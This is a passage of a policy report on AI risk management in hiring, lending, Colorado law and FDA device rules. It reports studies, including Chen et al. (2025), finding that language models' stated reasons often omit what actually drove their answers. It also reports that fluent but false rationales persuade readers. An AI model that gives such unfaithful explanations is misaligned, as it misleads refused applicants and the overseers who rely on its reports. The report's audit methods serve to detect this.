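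Reference counts give a rough idea of how much NIST draws on banking guidance. Ten of the 17 subcategories in the first five *Govern* categories cite SR 11-7, the OCC's handbook or Canada's Guideline E-23. In *Map*, only four of 18 cite SR 11-7 or the handbook. In *Manage*, all four subcategories on ranking and responding to risks cite both, but their reading lists are identical, so the count slightly overstates the use of banking guidance. NIST cites an accountability framework by the Government Accountability Office more often than the banking documents. It also cites Microsoft's internal standard, an ethics framework for US intelligence agencies, the companion guide to Singapore's national Model AI Governance Framework and many academic papers.

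The NIST framework borrows little from sector-specific rules, and its Playbook borrows a moderate amount. Most of what they borrow is management practices that do not require numerical forecasts: keeping an inventory of AI systems, allowing independent challenge, and deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. A retailer that adopts these practices, however, has no examiner who will ask to see the inventory.

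OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that replaced the 2011 guidance, also rescinded the handbook booklet. As a result, the Playbook now refers readers to withdrawn documents.

### Mapping a hiring tool and a chatbot

Under the first subcategory of the Map function, which covers context, an organisation documents the intended purposes, the "specific set or types of users", the settings and the relevant laws. The table gives invented examples of what an employer could write about a tool that ranks job applicants and what a developer could write about a general chatbot.

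| Map entry | Employer with a hiring tool | Developer of a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing whom to interview for call-centre jobs | Answering questions and helping with almost any written task |
| Users | Eight recruiters | Anyone with an account, plus customers of firms that build on the model |
| People affected | About 4,000 applicants a year | Users, and anyone they ask about |
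| Setting and laws | One country's employment law | Every country of sale, and the law of any field that comes up |
| Task | Ranking applications | Producing text |
| Out of scope | Other jobs, promotions, dismissals | Whatever the terms of use forbid |

The employer can act on its column, because the Map entries make clear what to sample and whom to ask. Suppose the tool selects 400 of the 4,000 applicants for interview. The recruiters read a random 200 of the 3,600 rejected applications without seeing the ranking, and find six people they would have interviewed. That is 3%, or about 108 people a year, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 230. Managers can use this estimate of one harm to decide what to do, such as having a person read every application just below the cut-off. The recruiters' judgement is not a perfect standard.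 NIST lists "hireability" among the qualities that nobody can observe directly, and a sample like this cannot show whether the tool and the recruiters share a bias.

Everything in the developer's column is true, but a tester could not plan a test from it. NIST recognised this problem in the Playbook, where it lists large language models and open-ended public chatbots among systems whose risks "may be difficult to map, measure, and manage". It suggests building a narrower product instead, such as a chatbot with templated replies that follow a set path. On the same page, NIST writes that an organisation may consider a "no-go" decision if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult. A developer who followed both suggestions would probably not have released a general chatbot.

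Developers released general-purpose models anyway, so the practical question is what they can usefully write. They could map the most common uses. Suppose a developer sorts ten million daily conversations by topic and maps the 50 largest groups, which cover 80% of the total. That takes 50 separate exercises and leaves two million conversations a day unmapped. Those could easily include some of the worst uses, such as a landlord asking the chatbot to choose between tenants.

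Another option is to assess what the model can do, whatever its purpose. This works for dangers that are much the same in any setting, but not for those that depend on who is asking and why. A developer can also tell deployers what it has found, since the framework's Manage function includes documenting the remaining risks for buyers. The deployer then maps its own use, which it understands better than the developer does. For example, a bank maps the assistant in its app, and the developer maps the model.

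This division of labour works if the deployer knows it is a deployer. A recruiter at a firm with no hiring tool might paste 60 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. The firm would then be using the chatbot as a hiring tool, but nobody would have mapped that use. To the developer it would be one conversation among ten million, and the recruiter's manager might never hear about it. NIST suggests that organisations review "off-label" uses and document their decisions, but they can only do this for uses they know about.

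UC Berkeley researchers, responding to a 2022 draft of the framework, recommended that mapping cover other possible uses of a system as well as the intended ones. The final version lists "anticipating risks of the use of AI systems beyond intended use" among the benefits of the Map function. This takes a short brainstorming session for the hiring tool, but it is all of the mapping work for the chatbot.

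### The Generative AI Profile and the revision

NIST's main addition for language models was the Generative AI Profile of July 2024. A profile adapts the framework to a setting or a technology. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, puts the additions at more than 200 suggested actions across 12 kinds of risk. According to the summary in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, the 12 include:

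- confabulation, which means confident false statements
- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- data privacy and information security
- harmful bias
- "human-AI configuration", which covers how people and systems work together

This gave developers a different place to start. A developer that cannot list its users' purposes can still test how often a model invents facts, or whether it will help someone make a nerve agent. The Profile is probably the closest thing in the NIST material to a usable version of the Map function for a general chatbot. But for the ordinary risks, results on such tests may not predict how the model performs in a particular use, so the deployer still has to test its own.

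The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), the functions, subcategories and Playbook will probably stay largely as they are. But a Govern category on workforce diversity, a Map subcategory on the team's demographic make-up, and a Measure subcategory on the environmental impact of training look more likely to change. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried a notice that the update was under way and that the Playbook would follow. The Action Plan's changes would not help anyone map a system without a known context.

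### The version for financial firms

The Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. It has 230 control objectives, or about three for each of NIST's 72 subcategories. The framework came out of a Treasury-led partnership. According to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026), the members included executives from over 100 financial institutions (108, according to the software company Persistent), US and international agencies, and federal and state regulators. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry coalition, published the framework and developed it with the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, the body through which the industry works with government on security. The regulated firms thus had a large part in writing their own guidance.

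American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* explains the need for it partly by the confusion that generic guidelines and inconsistent terms had caused. The general framework already had the right topics, so most of what the partnership added was machinery:

- **A way to choose.** A questionnaire places a firm at a stage of AI adoption, and each control belongs to a stage. A bank with two pilot projects therefore starts with a shorter list. Leung (2026), who writes for compliance teams, advises most of them not to attempt all 230 on the first day.
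- **Owners and evidence.** The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that many controls specify how a system should behave, who is responsible, and what documents should survive an audit. NIST mostly leaves these to the organisation.
- **Shared terms.** The Treasury published an AI lexicon at the same time. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes its purpose as consistent communication between legal, technical and business staff.
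- **Supporting material.** KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* describes a user guide and reference documents. Related papers, which Grant Thornton summarises, cover explainability, data quality and AI-enabled fraud.

Two months later, the bank supervisors excluded generative AI from SR 26-2. A bank with a language-model assistant could still use the Treasury-backed controls, which FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026) describes as covering customer engagement and internal productivity tools as well as fraud detection. Until the OCC published its examiner framework in November, these voluntary controls, which the industry had helped to write, were probably the most detailed federally backed guidance available to such a bank.

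### Can anyone check it?

The main criticism of the general framework is that it is too abstract for anyone to tell whether a firm follows it. NIST made it abstract on purpose. The framework sets no risk tolerance, and its actions "do not constitute a checklist". NIST describes the suggestions in the Playbook as "specific but not too granular" so that they remain non-prescriptive. A firm that keeps an inventory and does nothing else can truthfully claim to use the framework. Shortening the text does not make it more concrete. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reduced the Map function to five recommendations, and one of them, to maintain awareness of and engagement with stakeholders and AI standards, is so broad that an auditor would probably struggle to find a firm in breach of it.

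The reply is that NIST never meant the general text to supply sector-specific detail. Each sector can do that in a profile, and NIST's own examples in 2023 were hiring and fair housing. On this view, the abstract general text lets hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies share a vocabulary. Other groups took up the idea of profiles early. For example, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2023), a think tank on technology and national security, wrote a national-security addition that built on the Map entries about purpose and users.

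The financial version shows that this can work. An auditor can check whether a control has an owner and whether the evidence exists, which is an improvement on "understood and documented". But the financial version took three years and drew on about a hundred firms that already had risk departments, validators and decades of experience with examiners. A sector without those would find it harder to write 230 controls, and even harder to know whether firms were meeting them. Evidence of a control also doesn't show that the result is good, since a bank could file a perfect record of the 300 test questions and still have the same blind spot.

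Sector-specific versions of the framework also do little for a company that develops a general-purpose chatbot, because the company doesn't belong to a particular sector. Its detailed guidance is the Generative AI Profile, and no one comparable to a bank examiner checks whether the company follows it. Pointing to sector-specific versions is therefore a much better reply to the criticism for deployers than for developers.

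### Adoption and effect

The framework is well known among financial firms, but it is less clear how much it has changed their behaviour. *AI Risk Management* calls it the de facto standard that regulators expect. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026, last reviewed by its publisher in October) more cautiously notes that no financial regulator has adopted it as a rule. These claims can both be true, and some state AI laws refer to the framework, which gives it more force in those states. Much of the commentary comes from law firms, consultancies and template sellers, who benefit when clients think the guidance matters. KPMG's account of the financial version, for instance, comes from people who contributed to that version.

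At a panel after the framework's release in 2023, reported by OODA Loop, one speaker said that most of her company's customers wanted help putting responsible AI into practice, and that the Govern function had worked well for this. The next step, she said, was to fit Map, Measure and Manage to particular uses. This is one company's impression of its customers, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The Playbook relies most on bank practice in Govern, and a firm can do most of Govern without knowing exactly what each system is for.

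Nobody seems to have measured whether the framework makes AI systems safer. In 2023 NIST left that evaluation to future work with the AI community and promised a formal review of the framework by 2028. The financial version's questionnaire could help because it sorts firms into stages. If the Cyber Risk Institute collected the answers, researchers could compare complaints and incidents at firms in the same stage that had adopted many or few of the controls. The comparison would need some caution, since careful firms would probably adopt more controls and have fewer incidents for other reasons.

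## Reasons for refusing credit, extended to other high-stakes decisions

A voluntary framework like NIST's gives a bank's customers no rights, but US law requires a lender that turns down a loan application to disclose its specific principal reasons. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details. Colorado later extended the idea to jobs, housing, insurance and other fields. The duty works only if a lender can find out why its own system turned somebody down. That is hard with a language model, even though the model will always produce a reason when asked.

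### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons for a refusal to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score. America's Credit Unions quotes this rule for its members in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

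Suppose an applicant scores 610 against a cut-off of 640. The bank compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 85 | 130 | −45 |
| Payment record | 130 | 160 | −30 |
| Income | 165 | 140 | +25 |
| Time in job | 115 | 100 | +15 |
| Time at address | 115 | 115 | 0 |
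| Total | 610 | 645 | −35 |

The applicant lost 45 points for high card balances and 30 for a late payment, so the notice gives those two reasons. An examiner with the scorecard can check them by subtraction. The applicant can use them too. With average balances the score would have been 655, and without the late payment it would have been 640, just enough for approval.

The CFPB also lets a lender compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, which can change the order of the reasons. If all applicants average 110 points for balances and 165 for payment record, the applicant's losses become 25 and 35 points, and the late payment becomes the top reason. So even with a scorecard, the "principal" reason depends partly on the benchmark. This does little harm, since both lists of reasons come from the calculation that produced the refusal. But the methods date from 1982, and the CFPB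 itself acknowledged doubts about how they apply to AI, as Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) recounts.

When a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons must relate to facts in the file that the officer actually reviewed. Nobody can test an officer's reasoning by removing a fact and seeing whether the decision changes, so the law has always accepted some reasons largely on trust. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it.

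A language model that reads the whole file and answers "refuse" fits none of these descriptions well, because it has no points to compare and no written trigger, and it is not a person the lender can question under oath.

### The CFPB circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender must give specific reasons whatever technology it uses, so not understanding its own model is no defence. The accompanying press release, CFPB (2022), called for specific and accurate explanations.

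The second circular, CFPB (2023), was about the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. The CFPB told lenders they could not tick the closest reason when none was accurate. Its example was a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops or what they buy. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains that the agency wanted specific reasons even if customers would find them surprising. A phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably have been too vague.

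Neither circular is in force, as the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and its acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

The duty still applies, because the circulars only interpreted it. Regulation B still requires creditors to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the official comment on accuracy remains in force. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to the notice.

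One of those changes makes accurate notices more important. The CFPB removed the provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, meaning claims that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. An applicant who suspects discrimination now has more need to show that it was intentional, and a false reason in the notice can be evidence of that. If a language model accidentally writes false reasons, the notice may make it look as if the lender discriminated when it didn't, or may hide discrimination that did occur.

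### Colorado's wider version

Colorado began with a single field, insurance. A 2021 statute, SB 21-169, barred insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The state's insurance regulator then wrote detailed rules, starting with life insurance. All three assumptions of a sector framework held reasonably well, because insurers knew what each model was for, knew who their customers were, and already kept records for a regulator.

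In May 2024 the legislature extended the approach with SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which covered "consequential decisions" in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Developers and deployers of AI that was a substantial factor in such decisions had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact at least once a year. Insurers that followed the 2021 statute counted as compliant.

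The AI Act also imposed a duty much like the one in credit law. A person who got an unfavourable decision was to receive the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Unlike Regulation B, the act also required the deployer to disclose how far, and in what way, the AI had contributed to the decision. A lender with a scorecard could answer that from the table above, but an officer who has read a language model's summary of the file would find it almost impossible to answer.

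The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the legislature moved the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) describes as a last-minute overhaul.

The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. It drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, it focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Crosman (2026) writes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the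 data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes.

Critics of the 2024 Act objected to its broad scope, its costs for businesses and uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also describes the political context, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and an EU agreement to delay parts of its own AI Act. A bipartisan committee in Colorado recommended the changes. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls the result "narrower and more operational", since the state no longer treats every AI-related business tool as high-risk. The replacement passed with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024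 law*.

The strongest argument for keeping the old duties is that individual notices cannot reveal a pattern. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and gives each of them a true reason. None of them can tell from their notice that the lender refuses one group twice as often as another. The 2024 Act required deployers to compare the groups before the harm happened. The new law's record-keeping may let the Attorney General do so later, but only if the office has the staff and chooses to look. The critics of the replacement seem right on this point, but they would still have to show that firms could carry out useful impact assessments of general-purpose models, since the assessments begin by asking what a system is for and these models have no single purpose.

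Colorado's Attorney General had until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on disclosure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The state's Department of Law has now adopted rules that treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services and set out when a company may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). In May, a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was pending, and Davis Wright Tremaine thought it might delay the law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

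A bank can show people their data truthfully more easily than it can give them true reasons, because it knows which documents it fed to the language model. But the list doesn't show which item mattered. The phrase "materially influences" raises the same difficulty, because establishing whether a model's summary influenced an officer requires knowing what caused the officer's decision.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

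A language model writes its explanation the same way it makes its decision, by choosing likely words. If someone asks why it refused an application, it produces a likely explanation for a refusal. Credit documents are full of high balances and late payments, so the model is likely to cite those even if something else, such as the name of the applicant's employer, led to the refusal. Having the model reason before it decides helps somewhat, because the decision then follows from text that includes the reasons, but the rest of the file still affects the decision.

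Anthropic tested how often written reasoning leaves out what influenced a model's answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would include it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations included the hint 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was no sign of a faithful one. Extra training on hard tasks made explanations faithful more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

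Both models are now old, and exam questions with planted hints are not loan files. Two 2025 papers test lending more directly. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (December 2025) had four small downloadable models predict loan repayment, bankruptcy and licence expiry. Each model's account of which facts mattered diverged from its SHAP values. The models also predicted poorly. On loan repayment, they scored between 0.59 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses a similar comparison and treats the models' own explanations as "unverified rationales", which seems the right default.

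The most useful of these studies for a lender is *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), because it tests stating reasons separately from finding them. Three language models explained the predictions of credit models trained on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. The language models repeated a ranking of the factors well when the researchers supplied one, but the rankings they worked out themselves generally matched the credit model's real one poorly. Language models seem to be much better at putting known reasons into words than at finding them.

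All of this relies on SHAP as the yardstick, and SHAP has weaknesses, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues pointed out for bank validation. It also needs far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that no current explanation method satisfies financial regulators' requirements for language models, partly because an exact SHAP calculation has to consider every combination of inputs. A scorecard with ten factors has 1,024 combinations. For a 1,000-word application, with each word as an input, the number of combinations has 302 digits. A bank can avoid this by grouping the words into ten sections or by sampling combinations, but the result is less precise. The argument therefore rules out exact word-by-word attribution, but a lender needs to know only whether the debts or the income mattered.

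Asking readers to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred a specially trained model's explanations of mortgage decisions to those of a model without that training, and rated them higher for clarity and trust. Clarity and trust are useful if the explanations are true, but they make things worse if the explanations are false. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of explanations that language models wrote for credit decisions, warns that a fluent, ungrounded reason can be more persuasive than the correct one.

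### Altering the stated reason

A lender can test a model's stated reason for refusing credit without looking inside the model. Suppose a language model has refused 100 applicants, each time with high card balances as the stated reason. Staff take each file, replace the balances with the average for approved customers, change nothing else and run the model again. If 40 of the 100 refusals become approvals, the stated reason decided the outcome in only those 40 cases, and the other 60 applicants would have been refused even with average balances.

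The result needs some care:

- The model's answers vary from run to run. If 5 of the 100 refusals flip when staff rerun the files with no change at all, perhaps 35 of the 40 flips are really due to the balances.
- A hundred files is a small sample. With 40 flips, the true rate among all such refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.
- Some applicants have two problems, either of which would be enough for a refusal. Suppose the notices also mention a late payment, and repairing both problems at once flips another 25 files. Those notices were right as a whole, even though repairing the balances alone achieved nothing.

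That leaves 35 refusals that the notices don't explain. Those applicants were refused for some other reason, and the CFPB's comment on scoring systems forbids leaving out a principal reason. Staff can look for it by changing a fact that the notices don't mention. If changing the employer's name turns 20 refusals into approvals, the employer's name is a missing reason. If changing the applicant's first name has that effect, the refusals may reflect discrimination by sex or ethnicity, which is a much more serious problem.

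The test is cheap because running four versions of 100 files five times each takes only 2,000 calls to the model. The main difficulty is keeping the altered files consistent, because a bank statement elsewhere in a file may still show the original debts. The result also no longer applies once the developer replaces the model. Regulation B doesn't require such a test, but a lender that cannot pass it would struggle to argue that its notices are accurate.

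### True reasons that do not help

Sometimes fixed rules make the decision and the language model only writes the letter. The causes of the decision are then no longer hidden, but other problems remain. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of written rules. Three sets covered US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four controlled access to computer systems. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, without changing the request, could have reversed the refusal.

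In one case, a family with more than $100,000 in assets and a suitable home of its own applied for public housing. Either fact alone made the family ineligible under the rules. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, gave only the assets as the reason for refusal and cited the correct regulation. A family that relied on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

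In six of the seven rule sets, when a refusal had several independent grounds, citing just one almost never showed the applicant how to overturn it. Models of 8 to 21 billion parameters passed the test on 23% to 70% of refusals with multiple reasons, and the five leading commercial models passed on 92% to 99%. With four or more independent grounds, even the leading models averaged only 84%. The test is also lenient, since an explanation can pass by naming the right facts without suggesting the right change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly as written worked only 8% to 56% of the time.

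Checking whether the reasons were correct did not catch these failures. Three language models used as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, and their ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When Arunkumar V asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge distinguished useful from useless explanations almost perfectly.

The comparison with credit is imperfect. On a scorecard, strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another, which is why either improvement would have been enough for the applicant with 610 points. But many lenders also have automatic-refusal rules, which work like the housing rules. Where those rules apply, the CFPB's advice that giving more than four reasons rarely helps may be wrong, because an applicant who fails five of them and is told of only four will be refused again even after fixing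 those four.

Arunkumar V found that asking the model for every rule that applied raised the pass rate of the weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points, though the letters got longer. Giving the model the complete list of reasons from the rule system worked even better, with an average pass rate of 95% for the three models tested, which included some of the weakest.

### Reasons from the lender's procedure

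That last result supports a reply to the worry about hidden causes. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and the bank's decision involves more than the model's output. If the bank has a clear procedure, it can take its reasons from that procedure without examining how the model works.

Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC from May 2021 to February 2025, has made the best-known version of this proposal. *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (Hsu, 2025) argues that banks should structure their use of language models so that people can find and fix errors, instead of waiting until someone can interpret the models. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* calls this approach "decision-focused". Hsu's main tool is a fixed chain of prompts, each producing something staff can check. His *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* sets out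 ten prompts for investigating possible money laundering. The model summarises a transaction, marks each warning sign as true or false, lists missing information, writes a narrative, checks it and finally recommends whether to report the case. If the result is wrong, staff can see which step failed and rewrite that prompt.

Hsu's example isn't a credit refusal, but the same method could be applied to one. Marking warning signs as true or false works well because a person can compare each mark with the file. The fourth prompt is weaker because it asks for a risk score and the five main factors behind it, with percentage weights. Those weights are the model's own account of its reasoning, which the experiments give people reason to doubt. The last prompt then lets the model weigh everything and recommend an outcome. Hsu concedes that written reasoning can be unfaithful, and that long chains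 can be brittle and open to malicious instructions hidden in documents.

A lender could use the model only to extract income, debts and late payments from the file, and have ordinary software apply the bank's written limits. Staff would check a sample of the extracted facts against the documents. The notice would list every limit the applicant failed. These would necessarily be the real reasons for the refusal, because the software would decide only by those limits. An applicant who failed a single limit would be approved if the relevant fact changed enough to meet it. The drawback is that the model would no longer assess anything that requires judgement, such as a letter explaining a spell of illness, and that is often why a bank wanted a language model.

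The other reply, made in the law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), is that human decision-making is also largely unknowable, and that generative AI can already be explained about as well for most decisions. The comparison is partly fair, since Regulation B has long accepted a loan officer's account of the reasons. But a lender can run the same file through a model 20 times, changing one fact each time, which it cannot do with an officer. One model may also decide for every branch, so if its reasons are wrong, they are wrong everywhere. Both differences are reasons to hold the model to a higher standard than the officer.

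Hsu's approach also requires the deployer to have a procedure. A landlord who lets a general chatbot choose a tenant has none, so the only reason rejected applicants could get is whatever the chatbot writes when the landlord asks it for an explanation.

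## Medical device rules and chatbots that give medical advice

A lender must give reasons when it refuses credit, whereas a software company's duties under US medical device law depend mainly on what it says its product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and software alone can count as a device. But companies do not present general chatbots as medical products, so the FDA does not review them, even though people ask them whether their chest pain is serious.

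### How a purpose makes software a device

Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that this test, from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, also decides which AI the FDA regulates, and that tools for scheduling or billing usually fall outside it. The test applies regardless of the technology, so a simple formula that calculates an insulin dose can be a device, while a very capable language model is not one if its maker sells it for drafting emails. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) makes the same point about generative AI, which does not by itself make a product a device.

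The FDA determines a product's intended use from the "objective intent" of the people responsible for selling it. Labels and advertisements are the usual evidence, but the FDA's regulation also lets it consider the product's design and the circumstances of sale. In 2021 the FDA clarified that an already authorised device does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it for something else. That clarification does not strictly cover a chatbot that the FDA never authorised, but it shows that the FDA gives much more weight to what makers say than to what users do.

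Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of software the act excluded: administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of certain data, and some decision support for clinicians.

The three assumptions of a sector framework hold well for a typical AI device, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its inputs are scans in a known format, its users are hospital staff, and each result can be kept in the patient's file with the doctors' later findings. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

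### What clearance compares

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices are in the middle one. Makers of devices in that class normally use the 510(k) route, in which the FDA decides whether a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. It compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance testing. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through the "de novo" process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

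A 510(k) clearance is therefore mostly a comparison with an existing device, not new proof that a product works. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, compares it with its predicate, d-Nav, an older insulin program. Intended use, users, setting and prescription status are all marked "Same", and the only difference in the table of general characteristics is the list of insulins each program supports. The entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". UpDoc's maker did have to show, in tests with patients and clinicians, that people could use the app safely, and it submitted detailed software documentation.

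The summary does not mention a language model. Yet according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the company bills UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. The doctor sets the treatment plan, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and the language model handles the conversation. This division probably explains why sources disagree about whether any generative AI device exists, since the answer depends on whether the conversation counts as part of what the FDA cleared. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised one. UpDoc's announcement came later that month, but MedTech Dive still reported after August that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

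UpDoc resembles the lender that uses a model to extract facts and ordinary software to apply the limits. The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make listed changes without a new submission. The company may add languages, new insulins or new ways of entering data, but the dosing logic has to stay deterministic.

A product for answering any health question probably could not use the 510(k) route, because there is no predicate with that intended use. It would have to go through the de novo process. If the FDA granted the request, later products could use this one as a predicate, so the first such decision could affect many companies besides the applicant.

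### The exemption for clinical decision support

Doctors have long used software that checks for drug interactions or brings up the relevant guideline. Congress exempted such software if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
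3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets those professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion rules out anything that advises patients directly, however good it is. To meet the fourth, a language model can cite the guideline behind its recommendation for the doctor to read. As with credit refusals, the citation may not show the real cause of the model's output. But a refused borrower needs the real cause, whereas a doctor mainly needs enough information to judge whether the recommendation is right. A language model can therefore satisfy the fourth criterion better than it can satisfy credit law, provided the doctor has the time and knowledge to check.

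In January 2026 the FDA revised its 2022 guidance on the exemption. Under the old version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally failed the third criterion. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Developers therefore don't have to add worse alternatives to a correct answer. But this is "enforcement discretion", so the product may still legally be a device and the FDA could change its policy.

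In the same month, the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products. Wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure without piercing the skin can now stay outside device regulation if their makers intend the readings only for wellness. The Congressional Research Service calls the two updates "somewhat deregulatory". Neither lets a company bypass the FDA to sell software that tells patients what illness they have.

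### Chatbots that claim no medical purpose

In the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. An app advertised for checking heart symptoms is a device, while a general chatbot that people mostly use for homework and emails isn't, even if both tell someone with chest pain, "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance." The EU's AI Act also relies on a maker's "intended purpose", so the same problem arises there.

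In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, the FDA explained that foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) are not generally intended as devices. A company that adapts one for diagnosis may be making a device. The FDA also warned that if nobody knows the limits of what a product will output, it is hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use or assign it a risk class.

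AI companies have since released features that come closer to being medical devices. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and data from wellness apps. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It said the new product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" but would help people understand their health and prepare for appointments. The same month, Anthropic announced that American subscribers could let its chatbot, Claude, read their health records and test results. Its suggested uses included summarising a medical history and explaining results in plain language, and it said Claude would refer users to professionals.

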